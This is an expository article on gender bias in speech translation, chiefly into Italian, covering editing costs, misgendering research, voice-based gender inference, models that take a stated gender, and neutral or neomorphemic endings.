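Savoldi and colleagues summarise their findings by saying that feminine versions took twice the time and four times the edits of masculine ones. Their averages were 2.2 times the time and 3.2 times the edits (12.7 edits per 100 words, compared with 4.0).

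The researchers also estimated who would bear the cost of the extra editing if a customer hired a translator to do it. Some agencies charge by the amount of editing. In the researchers' example, the full translation rate is €0.09 per word, and customers pay 35% of it for texts with fewer than 10 edits per 100 words and 40% for texts with 10 to 20. On average, the three Italian sets edited by professionals needed 10.9 edits per 100 words for the feminine and 4.6 for the masculine. A text of 5,629 words would therefore cost €202.63 in the feminine and €177.30 in the masculine, a difference of 14%. Other agencies pay a flat rate per word, so the customer pays the same for either version and the translator isn't paid for the extra editing.

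The 14% depends heavily on where the price bands begin. The feminine average is just over 10 edits per 100 words, where a higher price band begins, only because one set of biographies needed 16.5. The TED sentences needed 8.1, so their feminine versions would have cost the customer nothing extra, even though they took the translators 76% longer. The time measurements are therefore better evidence of the burden than the prices.

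This study tested text translation, but its TED sentences are ones from MuST-SHE that do not reveal the speaker's gender. The translation step of an ordinary cascade would get the same input if the speech recogniser made no mistakes. The results should therefore carry over to cascades fairly well for subtitles and transcripts that someone checks afterwards. A direct system that follows the voice would leave fewer errors to correct for most women.

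In live conversation, nobody edits the translation. The study's participants could read the translation and had instructions about which gender to use, but a speaker who needs a translation app usually can't read its output. She therefore spends no time editing, and the error reaches the listener.

Savoldi and colleagues also compared the editing effort with an automatic measure of bias, the difference between a translation's BLEU scores against feminine and masculine references. This difference had a correlation of only −0.19 with the number of edits and −0.18 with editing time, so a sentence's score on such a measure is a poor guide to how much editing it will need.

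### Misgendering and distress

The same wrong ending can mean different things to different people. An early draft of *MiTTenS* (2024), a dataset for testing translation systems, called all gender errors "misgendering". After comments from reviewers, the researchers changed the term to "gender mistranslation", agreeing that "misgendering" is most meaningful for trans or non-binary people. Most psychological research on misgendering is about trans and non-binary people, so it doesn't show how the masculine "nato" affects a cisgender woman.

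In *The association between microaggressions and mental health among UK trans people*, Wright, Lewis and colleagues (2024) surveyed trans adults about everyday slights, including wrong pronouns and intrusive questions about their bodies. Of the 574 people who gave complete answers, 94.8% said people had used the wrong pronouns for them. The researchers combined 14 questions into one score for lifetime experience of such slights. Participants whose score was one standard deviation higher scored, on average, 1.9 points higher on a 27-point depression scale and 1.6 points higher on a 21-point anxiety scale. Their odds of ever having attempted suicide were 1.6 times as high. These figures are adjusted for age, education, disability and several other differences between participants.

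The survey doesn't show that wrong pronouns caused the distress. It measured distress and slights at the same time, and people who are depressed may notice or remember more slights. Pronouns are also only one of the five kinds of slight in the score. *Beyond She and He*, a review of research on gender-neutral pronouns, reports that other studies have linked misgendering itself to more anxiety, hostility and guilt, and to social contact that feels less authentic, though these findings are also associations.

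Identity documents may be the closest parallel to the man's revealing subtitles, since they can also disclose a person's history to strangers. *Gender-concordant identity documents and mental health among transgender adults in the USA* analysed a survey of 22,286 people living in a gender other than the one assigned to them at birth. Average psychological distress on a standard scale was 12.2 for people with no documents in their preferred name and gender, 9.7 for those with some, and 7.0 for those whose documents all matched. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for poverty and family support, which may affect how easily people can change their documents. But most translations have much smaller consequences than identity documents, which people show for years, often to officials with power over them.

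Translation also differs from the situations in these studies because a speaker who can't read the output may not know about the error. Not knowing could spare the speaker the immediate hurt, but it also prevents them from correcting the listener.

### What trans and non-binary users report

No published study appears to examine trans people's use of speech translation, and few studies of gender in translation involve users. Savoldi and colleagues found 105 papers on gender in machine translation, mostly of text, and only 24 relied on people to assess bias. In 18 of those, people only judged the quality of the output. Five were surveys, and one developed its research with the affected communities.

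In the survey by Dev and colleagues, 19 non-binary people tried Google Translate and two other language tools. Seventeen (89.5%) could think of bad outcomes that translation might have for non-binary people. Respondents rated the severity of the harm from 1 to 5, where 3 meant it would noticeably affect lives and 5 meant it would significantly hinder them. Of the 17 who rated representational harm from translation, 11 chose 4 or 5, as did eight of the 15 who rated allocational harm. Respondents' examples included a refused visa and a criminal conviction based on mistranslated evidence.

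The respondents were judging what could happen, so their answers can't be used to estimate how often it does. They all knew something about AI, and all but two were white. Most of their examples involved text translation into English, where a system has to choose "he" or "she" for someone other than the speaker. Words that refer to the speaker raise a similar problem in translation from English.

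*Speaking from Experience* is more relevant to systems that infer gender from the voice. It is based on interviews with trans and non-binary users of voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, who had substantial concerns about how developers think about gender, and about privacy and safety. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers find conventional voice AI overlooks trans and nonbinary users*, 13 of the 15 participants were negative about how the assistants' voices represented them, and 11 said the assistants were not designed for them. Participants also objected to equating gender with a range of pitch, as a translation system in effect does if it chooses "nata" for high voices and "nato" for low ones.

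Some people speak through a device that reads out what they type or select. *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency* (Hope, Francis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed three non-binary users of such devices. One had chosen a voice "based on intelligibility and not identity". In *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), eight non-binary users rated AI-generated voices about one point lower on a five-point scale than 45 men and women did. Commercial voice libraries sort voices into male and female, and some non-binary users had settled for a child's voice as the closest to a neutral one.

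Both studies are about the voice a device produces, and neither involved translation. But if one of these people used their device with a translation system that infers gender from the voice, the system would be relying on a stock voice that they may have picked only because it was clear. If so, the audio would contain no evidence about the speaker's body or habits of speech, let alone their identity.

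### Who bears the errors

The earlier estimate, based on averages from Fucci and colleagues, assumed that a model treats an unexpected voice like the typical voices it resembles. On that assumption, switching from SeamlessM4T, which defaults to masculine forms, to the encoder-decoder model, which chooses forms based on the voice, would raise the share of correct forms from 14% to 79% for typical women and lower it from 86% to 21% for trans men whose voices sound female. The gain and loss are equal because both groups get the same translations, and every feminine form that is right for the women is wrong for the men. For trans women whose voices sound male, the share would fall from 10% to about 8%.

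Using the voice would not harm all trans people. A trans woman whose voice sounds female, perhaps after voice training, would gain as much as any other woman. A trans man whose voice has deepened on testosterone would get masculine forms about nine times out of ten from either model.

For non-binary people, the effect depends on which forms they accept. Of the 19 respondents to Dev and colleagues' survey, 16 used "they", five used "she" and three used "he", with some using more than one. A model that follows the voice would help someone who accepts feminine forms only if their voice sounds female, and it would not help someone who accepts neither feminine nor masculine forms.

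*Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* offers a cleaner comparison than these two differently built models, because Microsoft researchers tested one model before and after training it to choose gendered forms based on the speaker's voice. The model had first learned from about 75,000 hours of speech with machine translations, which mostly used masculine forms. The researchers then selected two million utterances containing words like "I" and "my", had GPT-4 rewrite the translations to match each speaker's recorded gender, and trained the model further on these new translations.

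The table shows how often the model gave speakers the correct gender. The figures for typical voices were measured on MuST-SHE, and the others follow from the same assumption as before.

| Speaker | Spanish, before (%) | Spanish, after (%) | Italian, before (%) | Italian, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman whose voice sounds female | 10 | 87 | 9 | 85 |
| Man whose voice sounds male | 99 | 97 | 97 | 96 |
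| Woman whose voice sounds male | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Man whose voice sounds female | 90 | 13 | 91 | 15 |

This is the strongest result in favour of using the voice, but it also shows why further progress of this kind won't help everyone. A model that relies more on the voice will more often be wrong about people whose voices are not typical of their gender.

The total number of errors depends on how many such people there are. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men use a system, that 1% of each group have voices that sound like the other's, and that everyone says 100 gendered words about themselves. The 1% is invented. For comparison, Wright and colleagues cite census data that put trans people at 0.5% of the population of England and Wales, but many trans people have voices that match their gender, and many people with unexpected voices aren't trans. With the error rates from Fucci and colleagues,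 the numbers of wrong words would be:

| Speakers | Masculine default | Following the voice |
|---|---|---|
| 990 women whose voices sound female | 84,843 | 21,285 |
| 990 men whose voices sound male | 9,603 | 7,623 |
| 10 women whose voices sound male | 903 | 923 |
| 10 men whose voices sound female | 143 | 785 |
| All | 95,492 | 30,616 |

Inferring a speaker's gender from the voice would cut the total number of wrongly gendered words by about two thirds. But the 20 people with unexpected voices would get 1,708 wrong words instead of 1,046, and their share of all errors would rise from 1.1% to 5.6%.

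In a primary school, using the speaker's voice might not reduce the total number of errors. If a model treated every child's voice as a woman's, girls would get the wrong form 21.5% of the time and boys 78.5%. With the masculine default, the figures would be 85.7% for girls and 14.3% for boys. For equal numbers of girls and boys, the average is 50% either way, so using the voice would only move errors from girls to boys.

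### Do the gains for most women justify using the voice?

The strongest argument for using the voice is that the masculine default already does a great deal of harm to about half of all speakers. When a woman talks about herself, a product that gives her masculine forms 86% or 91% of the time hardly works for her. In the example with 2,000 speakers, following the voice prevents 99 errors for people with typical voices for every error it adds for people with unexpected ones. An added error would have to be 99 times as harmful as a prevented one to cancel the benefit.

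Ignoring the voice would also do little for women whose voices sound male, since they mostly get masculine forms either way. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) points out that a model describing a speaker in English may choose pronouns arbitrarily if it can't detect the speaker's gender, which raises the risk of misgendering. Such a model could write "they" instead, an option Italian grammar doesn't readily offer.

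The best argument against using the voice is that some errors do more harm than others. Using the voice adds errors for the same few people every time, and many of them are misgendered elsewhere too. A masculine ending is usually just annoying for a cisgender woman, whose gender nobody doubts, but a feminine ending can reveal that a man is trans or repeat a claim about him that he has spent years correcting. Conti and colleagues decline to recommend using the voice partly because of the harm to such speakers. Critics who call the practice reductionist would object even if it caused no extra errors.

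Errors also become more believable when a system is usually right. Suppose that a reader knows how each model behaves and has no other evidence of the speaker's gender. If women and men are equally likely to be speaking, and their voices are typical, then after a feminine ending from the encoder-decoder model:

*P*(woman | feminine ending) = 78.5 / (78.5 + 7.7) = 91%

For SeamlessM4T, the same calculation gives 14.3 / (14.3 + 9.7), or 60%. With the encoder-decoder model, a masculine ending makes it 81% likely that the speaker is a man, compared with only 51% for SeamlessM4T. Readers who know about the masculine default can therefore ignore most of the errors it causes, but a system that follows the voice gives them good reason to believe the wrong ending in the trans man's subtitles. This argument is weaker for readers who don't know about the default, since they may believe "sono nato" from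 any system.

The dispute depends largely on how much worse the added errors are, and no study has compared the effects of a wrong form on cisgender women and on trans men. A ratio of 99 to 1 seems too high for ordinary uses, such as asking for directions or chatting with a colleague. Of these two designs, following the voice would probably do less harm overall in a general-purpose app used mostly by adults. This is much less clear for published subtitles, where one disclosure can be permanent. The argument from numbers also fails for young children.

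Translation systems can also let speakers override the gender inferred from their voice. The Microsoft researchers, who built the most accurate of these voice-following models, agree that the voice is an incomplete guide to gender, and they built a second version with this option.

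## Letting speakers state their gender, or avoiding gendered forms

A recording doesn't show which gendered forms a speaker wants, but the speaker can specify them. The system then doesn't need to infer gender from the voice, although some systems still do. Another option is to avoid gendered forms, so that the translation fits any speaker and nobody has to state their gender.

A speaker's stated gender is easy to add to a cascade, because the translation step works from text and can take the gender as a written label. The cascade that Bentivogli and colleagues tested in 2020 got about 81% of women's words right in Italian with such a label, and 32% without it. Direct systems are harder to control, because they also receive the voice, which may not match the label.

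### One model with a tag, or two specialised models

Gaido and colleagues compared two ways of giving a direct system the speaker's stated gender. Both started from the same base model, whose only information about the speaker was the audio.

The first method adds a gender tag, a special token that stands for "feminine" or "masculine". A decoder normally begins every translation from the same fixed marker. The researchers replaced this marker with the tag and trained the model further on TED talks labelled with the speakers' pronouns. At each step the decoder then computes:

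*p*(next token | stated gender, tokens so far, audio)

They also tried adding the tag to every frame of the audio, which worked less well. Adding it to every word the decoder had already produced lowered the Italian BLEU score from 27.5 to about 22.

The second method uses two specialised models. The researchers trained one copy of the base model further on women's talks only and another on men's talks only. The system sends each recording to the copy that matches the speaker's stated gender.

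The table shows the results on sentences whose words don't reveal the speaker's gender. Here the stated gender always matched the speaker's.

| | Italian, all words (%) | Italian, feminine (%) | Italian, masculine (%) | French, all words (%) | Italian BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.3 | 33.6 | 80.5 | 56.2 | 27.5 |
| One model with a tag | 66.8 | 69.8 | 63.7 | 70.3 | 26.2 |
| Two specialised models | 87.0 | 79.8 | 95.1 | 86.5 | 27.8 |

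The tag doubled the accuracy of the forms used for women but reduced it for men. Gaido and colleagues suggest that the tags, which start out as random numbers, disturbed the base model's learned masculine default. The specialised models improved accuracy for both women and men. One man in the benchmark mentions "the woman who wanted to know me as an adult". The base and tagged models translated "adult" as the feminine "adulta", probably because of the word "woman", while the specialised model correctly used "adulto".

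Two models take more resources to train, store and update than one, and each learns from only part of the data. For Italian, the women's model was trained on about 72,000 segments and the men's on about 179,000. Both methods need recordings with gender labels.

### When the stated gender contradicts the voice

Speakers most need to state their gender when their voice suggests a different one. To simulate this mismatch, Gaido and colleagues gave the systems ordinary recordings with the opposite gender stated, and counted the stated gender as correct.

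In Italian, when the speaker had a man's voice and feminine forms were requested, the tagged model was right 45.8% of the time and the specialised model 64.6%. When the speaker had a woman's voice and masculine forms were requested, the tagged model was right 38.2% of the time and the specialised model 94.2%.

The next table shows these results as the percentage of words that came out feminine. A system that always followed the request would have 100 in the first column and 0 in the second, whatever the speaker's voice. The last two rows come from a later model in *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models*.

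| System and voice | Feminine requested (%) | Masculine requested (%) | Effect of the request (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged model, woman's voice | 69.8 | 61.8 | 8 |
| Tagged model, man's voice | 45.8 | 36.3 | 10 |
| Specialised models, woman's voice | 79.8 | 5.8 | 74 |
| Specialised models, man's voice | 64.6 | 5.0 | 60 |
| Later tagged model, woman's voice | 84.0 | 6.6 | 77 |
| Later tagged model, man's voice | 69.0 | 7.3 | 62 |

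In the 2020 tagged model, changing the request moved the result by only 8 to 10 points, while changing the voice moved it by about 25. The model mostly ignored what the speaker had asked for. (Men and women also say slightly different things in the talks, so the voice may not account for all 25 points.)

The specialised models did far better, but they produced masculine forms for women's voices more reliably than feminine forms for men's voices. The base model already used the masculine for about two thirds of women's words, and further training on men's talks strengthened that tendency, so a woman's voice made almost no difference. To produce feminine forms for a man's voice, the model has to override both its masculine default and the cue from the voice. The women's model had less data to learn this from, and almost none of it paired feminine forms with a low voice.

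Gaido and colleagues' conclusion that the specialised models rely only on the stated gender is nearly true for masculine requests. For feminine requests, the voice still has some influence, as accuracy falls from 80% for women's voices to 65% for men's.

None of the speakers in this test was known to be trans, and a cisgender man's recording is an imperfect substitute for a trans woman's. In the Brazilian listening study by Martinho, Lopes and colleagues, listeners rated trans women's voices as less masculine on average than cisgender men's, so many trans women's voices may conflict less with the gender they request. A trans woman might also talk about herself in ways that the men in TED talks don't. The test shows whether a system can ignore a typical man's or woman's voice when told to, but its percentages aren't estimates of how often trans people would be misgendered.

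A labelled cascade avoids this problem because its translation step has no access to the voice. The 81% that Bentivogli and colleagues' system achieved for women should therefore also hold for a trans woman with a deep voice, as long as the recogniser transcribes her correctly. That is better than any direct system in the table.

### Why the first tagged model failed

The later study traced the problem to the 2020 model's training, not to the tag itself. The model had learned to use the voice before it received any tags, and further training didn't undo this. When the researchers trained a model from scratch with tags, it followed them. It got 84.0% of women's words right when the requested gender matched the voice, compared with 73.3% for specialised models trained on the same data, and its BLEU score was about the same (27.2 against 27.4).

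The single model also did better than the specialised models when the speaker's voice conflicted with the requested gender. When a man's voice was paired with a request for feminine forms, it was right 69.0% of the time, against 56.1% for the specialised models. When a woman's voice was paired with a request for masculine forms, it was right 93.4% of the time, against 80.9%. One model can therefore replace two, but only if the developer trains it from the start, which for a large commercial system could cost much more than adapting an existing model.

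The researchers also tried to stop the model from using the voice to infer gender at all. In one experiment, they attached a small classifier trained to predict the speaker's gender from the encoder's vectors, and reversed its training signal so that the encoder learned to make the classifier fail. In another, they altered the pitch and formants of half of the training recordings at random.

Neither the reversed classifier nor altering the recordings helped the model trained from scratch. The reversed classifier lowered its accuracy on women's words from 84.0% to 70.9%, and from 69.0% to 58.7% when a man's voice came with a request for feminine forms. Altering the recordings did less damage. The researchers think that a model with less access to the voice defaults to masculine forms instead of relying more on the tag. Even with the voice hidden, a model therefore still needs to be trained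 to follow the speaker's request.

### Swapping the internal language model

For developers who can't retrain their system or don't have recordings with gender labels, *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation* offers a method that adjusts the speech model's output during translation without changing the model itself.

The researchers subtract an estimate of the decoder's internal language model (its predictions without the audio), which usually favours the masculine. They then add a separate language model that has learned from text in the gender the speaker asked for. The system then picks the translation *y* of the audio *x* with the highest score:

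score(*y*) = log *p*_base(*y* | *x*) − *β*₁ log *p*_internal(*y*) + *β*₂ log *p*_gendered(*y*)

The weights *β*₁ and *β*₂ control how strongly the system corrects itself. If they are too low, the system still defaults to masculine forms, and if they are too high, it writes fluent sentences that no longer match what the speaker said.

For a choice between two words, the formula multiplies the odds. In an invented example, the base model considers "nato" twice as likely as "nata", so the odds of "nata" are 0.5. The internal language model gives "nato" 85% and "nata" 15%, the feminine language model gives "nata" 95% and "nato" 5%, and both weights are 0.3:

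0.5 × (85/15)^0.3 × (95/5)^0.3 ≈ 0.5 × 1.7 × 2.4 ≈ 2.0

"Nata" is now twice as likely as "nato". Without subtracting the internal language model, it would be only 1.2 times as likely. In the researchers' experiments, subtracting the model improved both gender accuracy and translation quality.

To train the two gendered language models, they searched a large collection of web text for first-person sentences that reveal the writer's gender, such as the Spanish "Soy nueva en esta zona" ("I am new to this area", written by a woman). Such text is much easier to find than labelled speech. To estimate the internal language model, they gave the decoder the average of the encoder's vectors over the training data. This average is a better substitute for missing audio than the zeros that Conti and colleagues used.

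The method raised accuracy on women's words from 50% to 75% in Italian, from 46% to 77% in Spanish and from 52% to 79% in French. Accuracy on men's words also rose, by 8 to 12 points, and accuracy on words about other people didn't fall. The method did about as well as specialised models trained on the same talks.

The method also helped when the voice contradicted the request, though not enough. The table gives averages for the three languages.

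| Voice and request | Base model (%) | Specialised models (%) | Swapped language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's voice, masculine requested | 50.9 | 83.0 | 70.6 |
| Man's voice, feminine requested | 26.1 | 54.7 | 58.1 |

A woman whose voice sounds male would still get the wrong form for about four words in ten, even after asking for the right one. The method changes only the decoder's preferences, so a strong masculine signal in the audio can outweigh it.

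In these conflicting cases, the swapped language model and the specialised models both scored about 2.5 BLEU points lower than the base model. The researchers suspect that the gender-specific models had learned differences in how women and men talk, as well as in their grammar. If so, asking for feminine endings could also change a speaker's choice of words.

The main practical drawback is that running extra models for every word slows the system from 165 tokens per second to 100. The researchers didn't optimise their program, and running the models in parallel would recover some of the lost speed.

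### Microsoft's automatic, masculine and feminine modes

*Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems*, a paper from Microsoft, combines voice-based inference with a choice for the speaker. In Masculine and Feminine modes, the model is meant to use the chosen forms regardless of the voice, and in a third mode, Auto, it infers the form from the voice. A token at the start of each translation specifies the target language and the mode.

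The important difference from earlier tagged models is the training data. The researchers had GPT-4 write both a masculine and a feminine version of each translation, so they could pair men's voices with feminine translations and women's voices with masculine ones. In Feminine mode, for example, the model trained on feminine translations of both women's and men's speech, so it could learn to ignore the voice once someone has chosen a mode.

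When GPT-4 did this rewriting with ten examples and an instruction to explain its reasoning, it got the speaker's gendered forms right 93% to 94% of the time. Without the explanation, it sometimes changed the gender of other people in the sentence.

| | Spanish (%) | Italian (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto, women's words | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| Auto, men's words | 91.1 | 90.4 |
| Feminine mode, all speakers | 89.1 | 87.5 |
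| Masculine mode, all speakers | 90.2 | 88.2 |

The researchers don't report accuracy separately for speakers whose voices contradict the chosen mode, but the averages set a lower limit. Feminine mode averages 87.5% in Italian. If women and men contribute equally to the test, it must be right for at least 75% of men's words, even if it is right for all of women's. By the same reasoning, Masculine mode must be right for at least 76% of women's words. The true figures are probably higher. Even the lower limit for men's voices with feminine forms is above the best earlier tagged model's 69%, although the systems differ in size and training data.

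The choice of mode can make a large difference to an individual speaker. If the model treats a woman whose voice sounds male as it treats typical men, Auto mode would give her feminine forms about 10% of the time in Italian. Feminine mode should do so at least 75% of the time.

In Italian, Auto mode was four to six points less accurate than the version without modes, which always infers gender from the voice. The researchers attribute this to the more complicated training that adding the modes required. A company that compared only the automatic results might drop the option of choosing.

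### What an automatic mode leaves unsolved

Most people never change a default setting, so Auto mode would set the gender used in most speakers' translations. It works best for people whose voices are typical of their gender. To correct a mistake, other speakers have to know that the app infers gender, discover that it got theirs wrong and find the setting, all without being able to read the translation.

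The automatic mode also needs a model that can tell women's and men's voices apart, and the Microsoft researchers trained theirs to do this explicitly. During training, a small classifier predicts the speaker's gender at every moment of the recording, and its errors count towards the total that the training minimises:

total loss = 0.1 × gender classification loss + 0.9 × translation loss

The developers taught the encoder to classify speakers, so the defence that a translation model makes only a grammatical choice is weak here. Selecting Feminine or Masculine changes the translation but doesn't remove the encoder's ability to classify, and the model may still represent the speaker's apparent gender internally. Someone who objects to the classification itself, and not just to its errors, would want a model without this training.

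None of the three modes suits a speaker who wants neither masculine nor feminine forms. The researchers leave non-binary speakers to future work.

Testing could also discourage developers from respecting a speaker's choice. Under the gender prompt in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, a translation is correct if its gender matches the speaker's voice. If a woman with a deep voice chose Feminine mode and the system used feminine forms, a judge that followed this prompt would give the translation a low score.

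Developers could keep the automatic mode but not make it the default. An app could ask every new user which forms to use, with "masculine", "feminine", "avoid gendered forms" and "guess from my voice" as equal options. All users would then make the small effort of choosing, instead of only those the system misgenders.

### One sentence, several ways to avoid the choice

The third option is to translate without choosing between masculine and feminine. A system can reword the sentence, use a new ending or show both forms. The table shows each method applied to "I was born and brought up in Mumbai".

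| Method | Italian | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine | Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai | 30 |
| Masculine | Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai | 30 |
| Neutral rewording | La mia città natale è Mumbai, dove ho passato l'infanzia ("My native city is Mumbai, where I spent my childhood") | 56 |
| New ending, schwa | Sono natə e cresciutə a Mumbai | 30 |
| New ending, asterisk | Sono nat\* e cresciut\* a Mumbai | 30 |
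| Both endings | Sono nato/a e cresciuto/a a Mumbai | 34 |
| Two translations | Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai / Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai | 63 |

Neutral rewording uses only established Italian, so every reader can understand it. It hides the speaker's gender, which suits someone who wants to keep it private but not a woman who wants the translation to show that she is one. Some non-binary people prefer new endings to rewording because the endings make their identity visible.

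Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) write in *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* that rewording to avoid gendered forms can be wordy, which readers accept more easily in official documents than in conversation, and that Italian arguably has no neutral equivalent for some words, such as "parent".

### How well systems reword

The standard test of neutral rewording is GeNTE, a set of 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament with Italian translations. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) extended it to Spanish, German and Greek under the name mGeNTE. The translation should keep a person's gender in the half of the sentences where the English reveals it, and should be neutral in the rest.

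In one study, five open language models were asked to label each sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. The models labelled sentences well, with average macro F1 scores between 0.83 and 0.94 (where 1 is perfect) depending on the model and language. They were much less reliable at translating neutrally. Most still used gendered words for many of the sentences they had labelled "neutral", often more than half. Success rates were lowest for Italian and Greek. The Greek result fits the models' weaker Greek translations in general, but their Italian translations were otherwise good.

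More instruction helped, especially for the larger models. They did best when the prompt described them as specialists in neutral language and included guidelines for rewording. The best model overall was Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters. When the researchers traced which parts of the prompt influenced its translations, they found that the label it had just written had about as much influence on neutral translations as on gendered ones. The model could correctly label a sentence as needing neutral wording and still produce a gendered translation.

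The scoring was strict, since one gendered word about a person made the whole sentence count as gendered. GPT-4o did the scoring and agreed with human annotators 92% of the time. The five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Rewording is also hard to score because there are many good answers. Three professional translators rendered "pensioners" in Italian as "le persone pensionate" ("pensioned people"), "chi percepisce una pensione" ("those who receive a pension") and "le persone in pensione" ("retired people"). Across the four languages, the translators' neutral wordings were identical in only 9% to 15% of cases. Scoring that checks for one expected word, as MuST-SHE's does, would miss most of these wordings.

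These results don't transfer directly to sentences about the speaker. The sentences that call for neutral wording mostly mention groups such as citizens or colleagues, where using "people" is an easy solution. "I was tired" needs a different solution, such as "ero senza energie" ("I had no energy").

### New endings

Italian has several proposals for endings that are neither masculine nor feminine. The two most popular are the asterisk and the schwa (ə), sometimes with a separate letter for the plural. Piergentili and colleagues built Neo-GATE, a test of 841 English sentences that researchers can adapt to any of these proposals. For each gendered word, Neo-GATE lists the masculine, the feminine and the new form.

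Researchers tested four language models in 2024, and GPT-4 did best. The table shows how many new endings GPT-4 got right for every 100 annotated words, and how many it put on words that shouldn't have had one.

| Ending | Examples in the prompt | Correct | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterisk | None | 43 | 46 |
| Asterisk | Eight | 56 | 45 |
| Schwa | None | 28 | 73 |
| Schwa | Eight | 59 | 47 |

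Without examples, GPT-4 used the new ending in 75% of the words it produced in any of the three forms when the ending was an asterisk, and in 60% when it was a schwa. These percentages are higher than those in the table because they exclude words that the model translated differently and do not account for misplaced endings.

Misplaced endings make a text hard to read. Mixtral, another of the models, translated "I hope the shaman can help us" as "Sperə che lə sciamanə possa aiutarci". The endings on "the shaman" are right, but "spero" ("I hope") is the same for every speaker, so it needed no change. A non-binary person who asked for the schwa might well prefer a correct neutral sentence to this one.

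*GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), a challenge for Italian language models, uses GeNTE and a schwa version of Neo-GATE, so developers can test a newer model on both methods together.

### Showing both forms

A system that shows both forms needs no information about the speaker, and a language model can produce them on request. *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) prompted Llama 2 for separate masculine and feminine translations and compared each with human references of both kinds. This worked well for Catalan, where the feminine output had a BLEU score of 58.6 against feminine references and 33.1 against masculine ones. It worked badly for German, where even the feminine output was closer to the masculine references (20.4) than to the feminine ones (16.9).

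Translation systems also produce combined forms when no one has requested them. *WMT24 Test Suite* (2024), which examined how systems translate adjectives in dialogues, found endings such as "o/a" in some Spanish output, and adjectives that have the same form for both genders.

Software can ask users which form they want instead of showing both. Michal Měchura's Fairslator, described in the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026), detects ambiguous words in a text, asks the user what they mean and rewrites the translation. It works from English into German, French, Czech and Irish, and the University of Vienna now supports a new open-source version. Měchura notes that Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple have all added ways to change the gender or formality of a translation.

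These tools suit someone writing an email, who can compare two versions before sending one. In a conversation, the listener sees both forms but often doesn't know which is right, and the speaker can't stop after every sentence to answer a question. Showing "nato/a" also offers only two genders.

### What exists for speech

GeNTE, mGeNTE and Neo-GATE all test written text. For direct speech translation, neutral and inclusive forms remain mostly a proposal. *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation* suggests adding a non-binary language model to the masculine and feminine ones. The new model would need only text for training, but the paper doesn't test the idea. The speech model would also need to be able to produce the new endings, which may never have appeared in its training data.

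A cascade could use these methods sooner. Its second step translates text, so a developer could use a language model there and instruct it to avoid gendered words about the speaker or to use the schwa. The cascade would then have the same weaknesses that the text benchmarks revealed. Speech recognition errors could cause further mistakes, for example if the recogniser transcribed "I" as "he".

Spoken output limits the choice further. An asterisk has no pronunciation, although the schwa can be pronounced like the last vowel of "sofa". A synthetic voice could read "nato/a" as "nato o nata" ("born, masculine or feminine"), but this would be tiresome to hear often. Of the three, only neutral rewording sounds like ordinary Italian.

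Human interpreters face the same difficulty. In a keynote at the workshop where Měchura presented Fairslator, Sofie Decock reported an experiment in which training in non-binary language made interpreters more fluent and accurate.

### What stating a gender costs the speaker

A stated gender is personal information. For most people it reveals nothing new, but a company that stores "masculine" next to a recording of a voice that sounds female could infer that the speaker may be trans. The safest design would keep the choice on the device and delete it on request. It would also ask users which grammatical forms to use rather than their gender, since the translation needs only the forms.

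People may want different forms in different situations. A trans woman who isn't out at work might choose the masculine for a business call and the feminine with friends. Preferences can also change over time, as the researchers who developed the language model method point out. A permanent account setting would handle both cases badly, while asking before every call would soon annoy people. An app could remember the last choice and show it where the speaker can change it quickly.

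Avoiding gendered forms requires no disclosure if the app does it for everyone. If only a few speakers choose neutral forms, the choice can attract attention. A colleague who sees schwa endings in one person's subtitles and gendered ones in everyone else's will probably infer something about that person's gender.

### Several speakers in one recording

All the methods for stating a gender assume a single speaker. Gaido and colleagues left out the few talks that had several speakers of different genders. In a recorded meeting, one gender tag would make the system use the same gendered forms for everyone.

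On a video call, each participant could easily make their own choice, because each usually has a separate account and microphone. Two people who share a phone usually speak different languages, so the app could attach one choice to each language. A room with one microphone is harder, because the software would have to work out who is speaking, usually from the voice, and link each voice to a stated gender.

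A system that recognizes speakers by voice in order to apply their stated gender can still make mistakes because of how someone sounds. The speaker verification systems that Netzorg and colleagues tested made far more errors on people who deliberately changed their voices than on ordinary recordings. Halfway through a meeting, the software could mistake someone in voice training for a new speaker and stop using their stated gender. When a system can't reliably identify who is talking, it could use gender-neutral wording for that sentence.

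### Live subtitles

Readers of live subtitles have little time, so length matters. The neutral version of the Mumbai sentence is almost twice as long as the gendered ones, and two full translations are more than twice as long. The schwa adds no length but may slow down readers who haven't seen it before.

Rewording is also harder in live translation, because the system shows the beginning of a sentence before the speaker has finished. Once "Sono" is on the screen, the system can't easily switch to "La mia città natale è Mumbai" without deleting a word that people have already read. To avoid this, it would have to wait longer before starting, or plan a neutral sentence from less information than a translator of written text has.

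Few studies examine how people read such subtitles, and most concern other languages. For the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies*, Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem showed Dutch speakers a 90-second clip from the series *Sex Education* in which a mother talks about her non-binary child. Each version of the subtitles translated "they" as "die", "hen" or a plural pronoun. Dutch speakers use the first two for non-binary people, and a machine translation system had produced the third.

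On a five-point scale, viewers rated the subtitles' comprehensibility at 4.8 with "die", 4.4 with "hen" and 4.3 with the plural. Overall ratings didn't differ significantly, but the three groups had only 13, 23 and 10 people. The researchers had excluded 14 other viewers who remembered the English pronoun but not the Dutch one they had just read. The subtitles were prepared in advance, and two of the three versions used pronouns from professional translations, so the study shows at most that non-binary forms can be easy to follow when used correctly. It didn't test how well readers follow live translations with errors, such as an Italian schwa on the wrong word.
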